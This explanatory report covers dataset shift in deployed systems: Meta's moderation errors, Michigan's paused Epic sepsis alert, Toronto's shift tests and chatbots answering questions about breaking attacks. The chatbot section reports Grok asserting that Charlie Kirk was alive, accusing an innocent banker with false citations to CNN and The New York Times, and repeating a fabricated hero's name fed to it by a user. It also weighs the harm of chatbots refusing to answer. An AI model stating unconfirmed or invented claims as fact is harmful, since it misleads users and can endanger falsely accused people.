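Meta has since changed some of the rules and procedures behind these errors. In January 2024 it replaced its ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations with a narrower ban on "glorification", after complaints that the old definition was too broad. It also stopped giving strikes for unclear references to designated attacks. Later that year, Meta marked as complete a Board recommendation to explain publicly how it sets its thresholds for removal and human review.

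In November 2024 Meta launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and sends it to moderators likely to understand it. Meta (2025) expects this to reduce errors and help with future surges, but reports no measured results. The system is meant to improve human review, so it would not have helped the user whose Al-Shifa video never reached a person.

In an October 2024 letter, published in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), civil society groups told Meta that it had done too little about the excessive removal of content related to Palestine. EFF, a digital rights group, criticised a later policy change for allowing more hateful speech while Meta still relied on faulty automation and covered too few languages.

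In its final update on the BSR audit, published in December 2025, Meta says it has fully implemented 16 of the 21 recommendations. It dropped plans to give users more detailed reasons for strikes, citing other priorities. It also dropped work on tracking how often posts attack particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims. Those figures would have helped Meta judge whether hateful posts had become more common before it lowered a threshold again in the next crisis.

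## The sepsis alert that Michigan's hospital switched off in 2020

When hostile comments surged in October 2023, Meta kept its classifiers running and made them stricter. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital instead stopped its sepsis alerts, because the software was sending nurses far more warnings than usual in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The alert had missed most sepsis cases long before the pandemic, and some of the extra warnings probably concerned patients who were very ill. Both points weaken the usual explanation that the new disease made the model fail, though it may be partly true.

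### A score every 15 minutes

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* cites an official estimate that one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis. Treatment works best early, but early signs such as a fast pulse have many other causes. David Carlbom, a critical care doctor in Seattle, told Northeast Indiana Public Radio (2018) that no blood test or microscope can confirm sepsis.

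Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It is a form of logistic regression that uses vital signs, laboratory results and other information from a patient's record. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. At Michigan, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. The hospital's operations committee chose this threshold from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

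Karandeep Singh, a Michigan professor who studied the model, describes the score as the percent chance that a patient will develop sepsis within six hours. By that description, a patient who scores 6 has a 94% chance of not developing it in that time, so the hospital had accepted many false alarms even before the pandemic.

### From the first COVID-19 patient to the pause

Nurses noticed the problem first. Singh recalls in University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that they reported a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, attributes the decision to the hospital's clinical AI governing committee and notes that one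 of the letter's authors chaired the committee. Singh, who heads the health system's Clinical Intelligence Committee, is one of those authors.

Neither the letter nor the later study of 24 hospitals mentions a replacement for the alert. Doctors and nurses presumably kept looking for sepsis themselves, as they had done while the alert was on.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covers 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about four a week. It flagged 6,971 hospitalizations in total, 38 for each of those patients. Based on these earlier figures, pausing the alert may have delayed treatment for a few people a week while sparing nurses many unnecessary checks.

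Kamran and colleagues had scores for Michigan patients up to December 2020, so the hospital seems to have stopped the alerts but not the scoring. This is a sensible way to suspend a system, because staff get immediate relief from the alerts and researchers can still compare the hidden scores with what happened to the patients.

### Alert counts at 24 hospitals

Wong and colleagues collected scores from 24 hospitals to find out whether the nurses' reports matched a real increase. The hospitals belonged to four health systems, based in Ann Arbor, New York, Boston and St Louis, and the scores covered November 2019 to late April 2020. To make the hospitals comparable, the researchers aligned them by the date of their first COVID-19 case, applied a threshold of 6 everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The counts may therefore differ from the number of alerts that staff at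 each hospital received.

| Weeks after first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alerts per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9 |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9 |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11 |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15 |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21 |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23 |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23 |

Daily alerts rose by 43% between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Michigan's hospital paused its alert during the rise.

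A dashboard that showed only the total number of alerts would not have shown the start of this change. In week 1 the total was slightly below normal because hospitals were emptying, but alerts per patient had already begun to climb. Nurses are more likely to notice the rise in alerts per patient. A nurse who always looks after five patients would go from an average of one alert every two days to one a day.

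Some wards probably had alerts much more often than the average, which also doesn't show how much work each alert caused, so the burden may have been heavier than even one alert a day suggests. Larger hospitals generally saw an increase in alerts, while smaller ones varied more.

### Did the model break, or were patients sicker?

The letter calls the extra alerts "spurious" and says the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. The 24-hospital study, published four months later, is more cautious. It says distribution shift could have caused the increase, but that cancelled operations and sicker patients can explain why a larger share of patients triggered alerts. Singh is an author of both, so the two findings are not independent.

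Cancelled operations can explain only part of the increase. If the hospitals had only lost 3,525 fairly healthy patients who never triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts a day among the remaining 6,634 patients would be 14 per 100, not 21. Sending patients home also cannot raise the total number of alerts, so the other 410 a day must have come from new patients or from people whose condition had worsened.

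Many of those patients were in real danger. Wong and colleagues cite a finding that more than a quarter of people hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But for precision to stay the same, the number of correct alerts would also have had to rise by 43%. Because there were 35% fewer patients, the share of patients with a correct alert would have had to more than double.

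That is plausible if severe COVID-19 counts as sepsis, since viral infections can also damage organs, but much less so if only bacterial sepsis counts. Whether the model "broke" therefore depends partly on what the hospital wanted it to find. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, so even an accurate alert might have led staff to respond wrongly. This is probably the best justification for the pause, because it holds whether or not the model had become less accurate.

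Sicker patients can also make a model less accurate, so the two explanations can both be true. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine other hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had several illnesses. Sepsis may be hard to distinguish from such patients' other illnesses. A hospital that has cancelled routine surgery and filled up with COVID-19 patients is more like the hospitals where the model did worse than it was a month earlier.

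The 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether accuracy fell. Kamran and colleagues measured it using Michigan data from October 2018 to December 2020 and found that the alert ranked patients about as well as it had in the earlier validation. However, they combined more than a year of ordinary operation with the pandemic months, so their average could easily hide a sharp fall in March and April 2020.

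### Two-thirds of cases missed before the pandemic

The earlier validation by Wong and colleagues used data that ended six months before the pause. It shows what "normal" meant for this alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis. Its ranking ability was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing; Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies of the model and found a similar 0.65.

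Singh traces the gap to how Epic built the model. Epic used billing codes to decide which past patients had sepsis, though hospitals bill in different ways. It also dated the start of the illness to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, which trains a model to detect sepsis that clinicians have already recognised.

Kamran and colleagues tested how much this mattered by removing scores from progressively earlier points in the hospital stay.

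| Scores included | Ranking ability | Precision | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model appeared accurate when it could use information from after doctors had acted, but without that information it did slightly worse than guessing. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because less information exists early in a hospital stay. But the model failed before anyone suspected sepsis, which is when an alert is most useful.

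The same weakness may be another reason for the surge in 2020. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model used antibiotics as an input. If doctors gave antibiotics to COVID-19 patients as a precaution, those orders alone could have raised the scores. None of these studies tested this.

Epic disputed the validation. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it told Healthcare IT News that each health system has to set its own threshold to balance missed cases against false alarms, and that the model could have helped the 183 patients whom doctors might have missed. The point about the 183 patients is fair. The threshold argument is weaker, because Michigan's threshold was within Epic's recommended range and changing it cannot fix how poorly the model ranks patients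 by risk. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition of sepsis, but considers that definition less meaningful for patients.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means that people who receive many unhelpful alerts respond more slowly or start to ignore them, including the correct ones. If alerts have a precision of 12%, the chance that a nurse's next ten are all false is about 28%. At 5%, it is about 60%. After ten false alerts, a nurse might understandably dismiss the eleventh without checking, and the patient could die if that alert was correct.

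Sepsis alerts can also distract from other warnings. In *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (MedCity News, 2021), Andrew Wong, who led both the validation and the 24-hospital study, says alert fatigue "dilutes the importance of other alerts in the system" and contributes to burnout. Anand Habib, a physician in San Francisco, describes in the same article a patient whose lung disease caused breathlessness and a fast heart rate. The software flagged possible sepsis in this patient two or three times a day. Habib thought the warnings distressed the nurses, who had to wonder each time whether they were failing the patient.

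The only evidence of alert fatigue at Michigan in 2020 is the nurses' own reports. Singh says the 24-hospital study does not quantify fatigue. Alert counts do not show how many warnings staff ignored.

The alert was already missing two-thirds of sepsis cases, and raising its threshold instead of pausing it would have made it miss even more. The pause was easier to defend because the alert performed poorly.

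### What staff at the bedside notice

The letter proposes a checklist that groups the causes of distribution shift into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. For each cause, it lists what clinicians should report and what the hospital's AI governance committee should do. The table gives a selection.

| Kind of change | Example | What clinicians should report | What the committee should do |
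|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | An update to the records software changes how it stores a reading | Alerts that behave differently after the update | Check inputs and outputs, then correct the data or retrain |
| Population | A merger brings in patients from a rural area | Patients unlike those the ward usually treats | Check accuracy for that group and retrain on broader data |
| Population | A new disease arrives | Models that the event may have affected | Monitor performance, then deactivate or retrain depending on the cause |
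| Behaviour | New payment rules change how staff record diagnoses | Models that depend on diagnosis codes | Ask for advance notice and retrain if needed |
| Behaviour | Doctors adopt a new standard set of tests | Subtle changes in practice | Redefine the inputs or retrain |

Clinicians should also watch for predictions that conflict with their judgement. The committee should make reporting easy and tell people what happened after they reported a concern, because someone who never gets an answer is unlikely to report the next problem.

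Some of these problems can be solved without retraining. In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe an intensive care model that suddenly got worse when the data management software changed. The new software recorded identical measurements differently, and researchers fixed the problem by changing how they prepared the inputs.

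Bedside staff often know about a change before it shows on a dashboard, because they measure and act on a patient's vital signs before anyone enters them in the computer. Carlbom described a patient whose alert, a false alarm, appeared long after the medical team had stepped in. Staff also know why things have changed. For example, a nurse on a COVID-19 ward in March 2020 could immediately explain a cluster of fevers, whereas software that compares distributions could only detect the increase.

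The false alarms led Michigan's hospital to pause the alert within weeks, but the 1,709 missed cases came to light when researchers compared the scores with patients' records. The hospital was still using the alert when the pandemic began.

Staff may also miss changes that happen outside the ward. The supplement cites a study of new billing codes and payment rules for sepsis, after which recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately. The recorded death rate fell at the same time, which suggests that hospitals were applying the label to milder cases. Nurses might have seen no difference in their patients, but a model trained on those codes would have had a different target.

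The checklist is a reasonable starting point, but the letter does not test whether hospitals that use it catch failures sooner. It also does not specify how many complaints or alerts should lead to a suspension. For a new disease, the remedy it recommends depends on the cause of the problem, but Michigan's committee had to decide while the cause was uncertain. More than a year later, Singh and his colleagues were still offering two explanations.

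### The old model came back

AI in Medicine's *Dataset Shift in Clinical AI* says that the committee withdrew the tool, retrained it on updated data and safely redeployed it. Its only source for this is the letter, which doesn't mention retraining or redeployment.

The first-hand evidence, however, indicates that the hospital switched the old alert back on at some point after April 2020. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that Michigan was using the original model for live alerts until a second version replaced it, and their data on the new version begin on 11 November 2024. The hospital may have done so by November 2021, because Singh still described the threshold of 6 in the present tense when the 24-hospital study came out that month.

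Michigan appears to have brought back the same model once conditions had changed again, probably without retraining it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes the first version as having static coefficients, meaning fixed weights. The change in conditions would have removed the cause of the surge, but the model would still have had the weakness it had before. Researchers have tested retraining after the pandemic, but on data from Toronto hospitals.

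Epic released the second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and lets each hospital adjust it to its own past patients. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues followed the second version through 227,091 hospital visits at Michigan and three other health systems. The second version's ranking ability ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the original at every site.

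Michigan had the lowest result of the four. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, precision there was 13%, so about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The original version had a precision of 12% in 2018 and 2019 but caught only 33% of cases, under a different definition of sepsis. The new version therefore seems to find many more patients without making each alert much more likely to be correct. The 60% excludes nearly a third of Michigan's sepsis cases, in which patients became septic within the first hour and had no blood count for the model to use. If those cases count as missed, the new version caught about 42%.

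A threshold that works in one hospital may be wrong in another. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals test the model locally and temporarily silence repeat alerts. In their simulation, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts but could not make the remaining ones more accurate.

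### How many hospitals monitor their models

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. Prediction tools like this are now common. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 70% of US hospitals used AI in 2025 to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness.

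Monitoring is less common. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, most of them without continuous checks for drift. The two percentages come from different years and may not cover the same hospitals, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how many hospitals use unmonitored models.

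Even the 58.1% figure may be too high. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025) describes how one national survey measured monitoring. Hospitals reported what proportion of their predictive models they had evaluated, and researchers counted the hospitals that answered "most" or "all". A hospital could therefore be counted even if nobody was checking its sepsis alert.

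## Chatbots asked about an attack as it unfolds

Michigan's sepsis alert had fixed weights throughout the pandemic, but it received each patient's latest readings. The language model behind a chatbot also has fixed weights, and it has no information about recent events unless other software supplies it. Most chatbots can now search the web, but after recent attacks some denied that the attacks had happened, and some repeated false reports from the internet.

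### The training cut-off and web search

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Facts that appear often in the text become part of the model's weights. The collection ends on a date called the training cut-off, and the model learns nothing about later events. If someone dies after that date, the correct answer to "Is he alive?" changes but the model still has the old one, which is a form of concept drift.

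Retraining after every news event would be too slow, so companies use retrieval-augmented generation. The software turns the user's question into a web search and adds passages from the results to the question. The model then answers based on the combined text. The model's weights stay the same, so it needs a new search the next time someone asks.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) explains that searching uses computing power and slows the answer, so chatbots search only when they predict that a question requires it. These predictions can be wrong. On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, WIRED asked several chatbots about the raid. OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had a training cut-off of September 2024, answered "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search engine, also denied the capture and suggested that the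 user had seen misinformation. According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

Two days later ChatGPT answered the same question correctly. Columbia Journalism Review argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so ChatGPT had probably failed to search the first time. Perplexity said its software had flagged WIRED's question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it. That is a serious weakness for breaking news, because a question may look suspicious when the event is sudden and improbable, which is also when the chatbot needs to search.

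### Errors after the killing of Charlie Kirk

A gunman killed conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah on 10 September 2025. Many people asked Grok about the shooting. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly to posts on X (formerly Twitter). The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025) quotes a reply that called the video of the shooting a "meme edit" and said Kirk was "fine and active as ever".

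CBS News found a dozen posts from the following day in which Grok still said Kirk was alive. It also found ten posts that named the wrong suspect before officials identified the real one on Friday. In one case Grok accused a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto and falsely cited CNN and The New York Times.

Other companies' products made similar mistakes. Late on Thursday, Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears above search results, wrongly identified the last person to ask Kirk a question as the FBI's person of interest. The error was gone by Friday morning. Perplexity's bot on X called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario". Perplexity removed the bot from X and said it lacked recent improvements to the company's technology.

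Futurism reports that Grok eventually posted that Kirk had died, but by the next morning it was again posting that he was alive. A chatbot generates each answer from the same weights and whatever text it receives, so a correction in one conversation does not carry over to the next. The false posts also stay online, where people can share them and later searches can find them.

### A false hero at Bondi Beach

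On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney. A shop owner, Ahmed al Ahmed, took a gun from one of them. Grok repeatedly credited a nonexistent man, "Edward Crabtree", instead.

*Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (Atkinson, 2025) confirmed that the name came from a website set up on the day of the attack. Information Age traced how the name reached Grok. One user asked for the hero's real name, and Grok correctly answered Ahmed. A second user then gave Grok the text of the false article, and Grok repeated it as fact. In this case Grok had newer information and had already used it correctly, but it gave too much weight to an unreliable text.

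TNX Africa reports that Grok also misidentified a verified video of Ahmed's struggle with the gunman as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. Choosing better news sources might not have prevented this error, because Grok misinterpreted the video itself.

The first false answer about Crabtree appeared early on Monday, the morning after the attack. Users kept correcting Grok, and its answers gradually improved, but it still occasionally named Crabtree. Information Age does not say when it stopped. When the magazine asked xAI for an explanation, it received an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

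False material can remain available to chatbots for much longer. In The Straits Times' *Bondi Beach attack survivor tells of ‘trauma’ of online AI images*, a wounded survivor describes AI-generated pictures that falsely showed him faking his injuries. The pictures began to circulate within hours of the attack. In June 2026, more than six months later, he told a public inquiry that many such images were still online.

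### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests how chatbots respond to false claims. Each audit covers ten false claims that are spreading online. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and an attempt to make the chatbot write misinformation. Analysts record whether each chatbot debunks the claim, declines to answer or repeats the claim. Repeating a claim with only a warning to be cautious counts as a failure.

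According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The share of prompts they declined fell from 31% to zero. The table adds two more audits, one from the launch of NewsGuard's monitor, reported in MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, and one from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which covered 11 chatbots. The last column excludes declined prompts.

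| Audit | Repeated the claim | Declined | Debunked the claim | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

NewsGuard attributes the increase to web search and to chatbots now answering every prompt. These changes probably explain part of it, but chatbots already answered 95% of prompts in July 2025, when only 20% of their responses were false. The share of false responses then rose by 15 percentage points in a month. The choice of claims may explain much of this rise, because with only ten claims, a single claim that gets a false response from every chatbot on every prompt adds ten points to the average.

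The results for individual chatbots are even less certain. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* lists August 2025 failure rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, or three and five failures out of 30 prompts each.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% across 11 chatbots for January 2026. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

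A different test produced a similar result in July 2026. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers asked six chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. None of the prompts asked for misinformation, so the result is not directly comparable with the regular audits.

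### What the audits cannot show

NewsGuard's audits test chatbots only on false claims. A chatbot that called every surprising report a hoax would get a perfect score, even though it would also tell people that Kirk was alive and Maduro was still free. The audits measure whether chatbots repeat falsehoods but not whether they deny real events. An audit for emergencies would need to include true reports that sound unlikely.

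The audits also do not measure how often ordinary users get false answers, because NewsGuard chooses difficult claims and writes a third of its prompts as a propagandist would. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends these prompts by saying that real people use chatbots this way. That justifies including them, but not treating 35% as the error rate for all news questions. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results, since it offers its own news chatbot and advertises it by pointing to other chatbots' failures.

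NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread, when fact-checkers may already have debunked them, whereas someone near an attack asks within minutes. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, measured part of the effect of timing in 2026 by questioning chatbots just before it published each fact check and again afterwards. In five months it found 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged aircraft window gave the right answer once the fact check was online, but two Gemini models still called a fake picture of Earth genuine.

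Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked, so these counts are not error rates. It tested the models through an interface for software developers, which OpenAI objected was not the usual ChatGPT experience. Google said the Gemini models were out of date.

### What a company can do in the first hours

Retraining is the least useful response on the day of an attack, partly because the available text is still full of early mistakes that the new model could learn. It makes more sense later, to teach a model when to search and which sources to trust.

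Correcting a single answer is fast, but the correction may not last, as Grok's reversal about Kirk shows. Blocking AI answers to the question is more reliable. After NPR told Microsoft which questions its Bing search engine had summarised incorrectly, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, so users presumably saw only the ordinary links. This suspension was very narrow, but someone had to find each error first, and a user who words the question differently might still get a false summary.

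A company can also limit which sources a chatbot uses. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) asked three voice assistants to produce false claims. ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ always declined. NewsGuard, which published the test, attributes Alexa+'s result to its access to accurate news, but other differences between the products could explain it.

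Restricting sources would have excluded the website that invented Edward Crabtree. It might not have protected the banker in Toronto, because Grok attributed that accusation to well-known news organisations. The software also has to check that the cited article exists and supports the answer. Reliable outlets will have confirmed very little in the first hour, so the correct answer will often be that nobody knows yet.

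Showing the date of a chatbot's information takes almost no effort, but it doesn't help if the rest of the answer doesn't take it into account. Perplexity's answer about the raid on Venezuela included a note that its information was from late 2025, but still denied that the raid had happened. It should have told the user that it could not confirm recent events.

The most restrictive option is to decline all questions about the attack for some hours. This would be a suspension by topic, whereas Uber suspended surge pricing by area during the London Bridge attack. Declining prevents false answers but also withholds correct ones. In NewsGuard's audits, chatbots gave 14 more correct answers per 100 prompts in August 2025 than a year earlier, when they declined more often, but also 17 more false ones. On these figures, declining looks better if a false answer does at least as much harm as a correct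 one does good. But using July 2025 instead of August gives 24 more correct answers and only two more false ones. The results vary too much between audits to show whether declining is better.

The companies' public statements offer little guidance on this choice. OpenAI referred NPR to its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. Under those rules, the assistant should focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources". This does not cover what to do before reliable sources have reported anything.

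### The harm from refusing to answer

Someone near an attack may need to know which streets the police have closed, which hospital is taking the injured or whether a warning is real. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the attack may delay them. Chatbots can also help people who can't read the local language. NewsGuard itself wrote, in a passage The Decoder quoted, that refusing had "left users in the dark".

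Sending people to a search engine is not always safer. In NPR's test, the chatbots challenged false stories more often than ordinary search results did. But many of those stories had been online for weeks or months, so the chatbots may lose this advantage in the first hour of an attack.

A company can avoid much of this harm by suspending answers to only some kinds of question. It could stop the chatbot from naming suspects, victims or rescuers until officials or several independent news organisations have confirmed the names. Most people lose little by waiting for a suspect's name, while a false accusation can endanger an innocent person. After Kirk's death, this restriction would have lasted less than two days. The chatbot could still pass on police instructions, with a link and the time of the latest update.

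## Toronto hospital models: shift tests and triggered retraining

A hospital that predicts patient deaths has to wait weeks to learn whether its predictions were right. Researchers in Toronto tested whether software could detect a shift in patient data without waiting for outcomes and then retrain the hospital's model. Their records include the first wave of COVID-19, when Michigan's hospital relied on nurses' complaints to detect problems. Retraining after an alarm worked better than leaving the model alone. But in the first weeks of the pandemic, a model retrained with the researchers' preferred settings would have learned from almost no COVID-19 patients.

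### Seven hospitals and one prediction

*Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts*, a March 2023 preprint by Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, analysed 109,802 admissions to the general medical wards of five academic and two community hospitals. The June 2025 journal version, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, covers 143,049 patients admitted between January 2010 and August 2020.

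The model predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. It makes its first prediction 24 hours after admission and a new one every day, using 91 inputs such as laboratory results, blood transfusions and imaging reports. It is a long short-term memory network, a neural network that reads measurements in order, so it can use trends over up to six days. The researchers trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019 and 2020. Its ranking ability varied from 0.87 for infectious diseases to 0.75 for a group of mostly palliative care patients.

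Most patients survive, so a hospital could need many months to record enough deaths to show that a model's accuracy has fallen. The Toronto researchers therefore looked for a test that doesn't require data on patient outcomes.

### Comparing the model's outputs

Comparing 91 inputs over six days would mean comparing up to 546 numbers per patient. The researchers compared the model's outputs instead, in five steps:

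1. Train the model on reference cases, such as patients from earlier years or from one type of hospital.
2. Run it on other reference cases and on the new cases, and keep only its outputs.
3. Measure the gap between the two sets of outputs.
4. Calculate the P value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.
5. Raise an alarm if the P value is below a chosen limit.

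To monitor the model over time, the researchers repeated the test every day on cases from the previous 14 days, roughly the average length of a hospital stay.

Using outputs makes the test practical and means it ignores input changes that don't affect the predictions. However, it can miss concept drift. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that was trained to predict deaths from COVID-19 before there were vaccines and would dangerously overestimate the risk afterwards. If vaccinated patients had the same readings as earlier patients but survived more often, the model's outputs would not change, so the test would not detect the drift.

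In the preprint, the researchers updated the reference cases every day with the latest 25,000 patients. This keeps the comparison current, but slow drift gradually becomes part of the reference. After a lasting shock, the alarm could also stop once the reference contained enough new cases, even if nobody had repaired the model.

### Maximum mean discrepancy with six patients

The journal version measures the gap with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which the researchers chose after comparing several methods on artificial shifts, such as random noise in the inputs. In words:

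MMD² = average similarity within the reference group + average similarity within the recent group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the formula for n reference outputs x and m recent outputs y:

MMD² = 1/(n(n−1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(m(m−1)) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(nm) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out comparisons of a patient with themselves. The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two outputs are. If nothing has changed, two patients from different groups are on average as similar as two from the same group, so the result is close to zero.

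Suppose the model assigned risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 to three reference patients and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 to three recent patients. A simple kernel measures the similarity of two patients as 1 minus the difference between their risks. The average similarity is then 0.8 within each group and 0.5 between the groups, so MMD² = 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

A permutation test determines whether a gap of 0.6 is more than chance would produce. It pools all six patients, divides them into two new groups of three, and recalculates the gap. There are 20 ways to do this. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped reach 0.6, and none of the others exceeds 0.16. The P value is therefore 2/20, or 10%. With three patients per group, no P value can be smaller, so even these groups, which do not overlap at all, cannot meet a 5% limit. With four per group there are 70 divisions, and the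 smallest possible P value is about 3%.

With hundreds of patients there are too many divisions to try them all. *Kernel Mean Estimation by Marginalized Corrupted Distributions* (2021) uses 1,000 random ones. The usual formula, which appears in *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), is

P = (number of random divisions with a gap at least as large as the real one + 1) / (number of random divisions + 1)

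If four of 1,000 divisions produce a gap at least as large as the real one, P is 5/1,001, or 0.5%. The researchers do not specify in the main text of the Toronto article how they calculated their P values, but a permutation test is a standard choice for MMD.

Hospitals should base alarms on the P value rather than the size of the MMD² gap. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) warns that MMD² values are not comparable across kernels, so a gap of 0.6 may be large with one kernel and impossible with another.

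The permutation test also requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that when nothing has changed, it makes no difference which group a case came from. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) explains that under this condition, the test has its stated false-alarm rate at any sample size. Ten daily predictions for one patient break the condition because they resemble each other and all belong to the same period. A hospital should therefore keep each patient's predictions together when it forms the random groups.

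### Which changes set off the test

The table combines the two versions of the study. Where only one version reports an effect, the last column uses that version's result.

| Change | Did the test detect it? | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| From community to academic hospitals | Yes | Ranking ability fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over; mixed results for younger ones |
| From academic to community hospitals | No | The model transferred well |
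| Patients under 65 | Yes, more strongly for younger groups | No fall in ranking ability at ages 45 to 64 |
| Men or women only | No | Similar performance |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute care institutions | Yes | Performance fell |
| A more sensitive troponin test | No | None reported |
| Changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests at one hospital | Yes | Ranking ability fell by 0.12 for respiratory diseases, and by up to 0.26 for other groups |
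| The pandemic period as a whole | No | Performance fell during the pandemic |
| April 2020 alone | Yes | No separate figure |

Surprisingly, the shift test raised no alarm when two hospitals switched in 2015 to a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage. At another hospital, it did detect changes in how often doctors ordered BNP, a test for heart failure, and D-dimer, a test for blood clots. Both changes happened between 2015 and 2018, but the journal version contradicts itself on which came first. Doctors usually order a test because they suspect a particular problem, so the order itself contains information. When ordering habits change, a model can lose that information even though the laboratory works as before.

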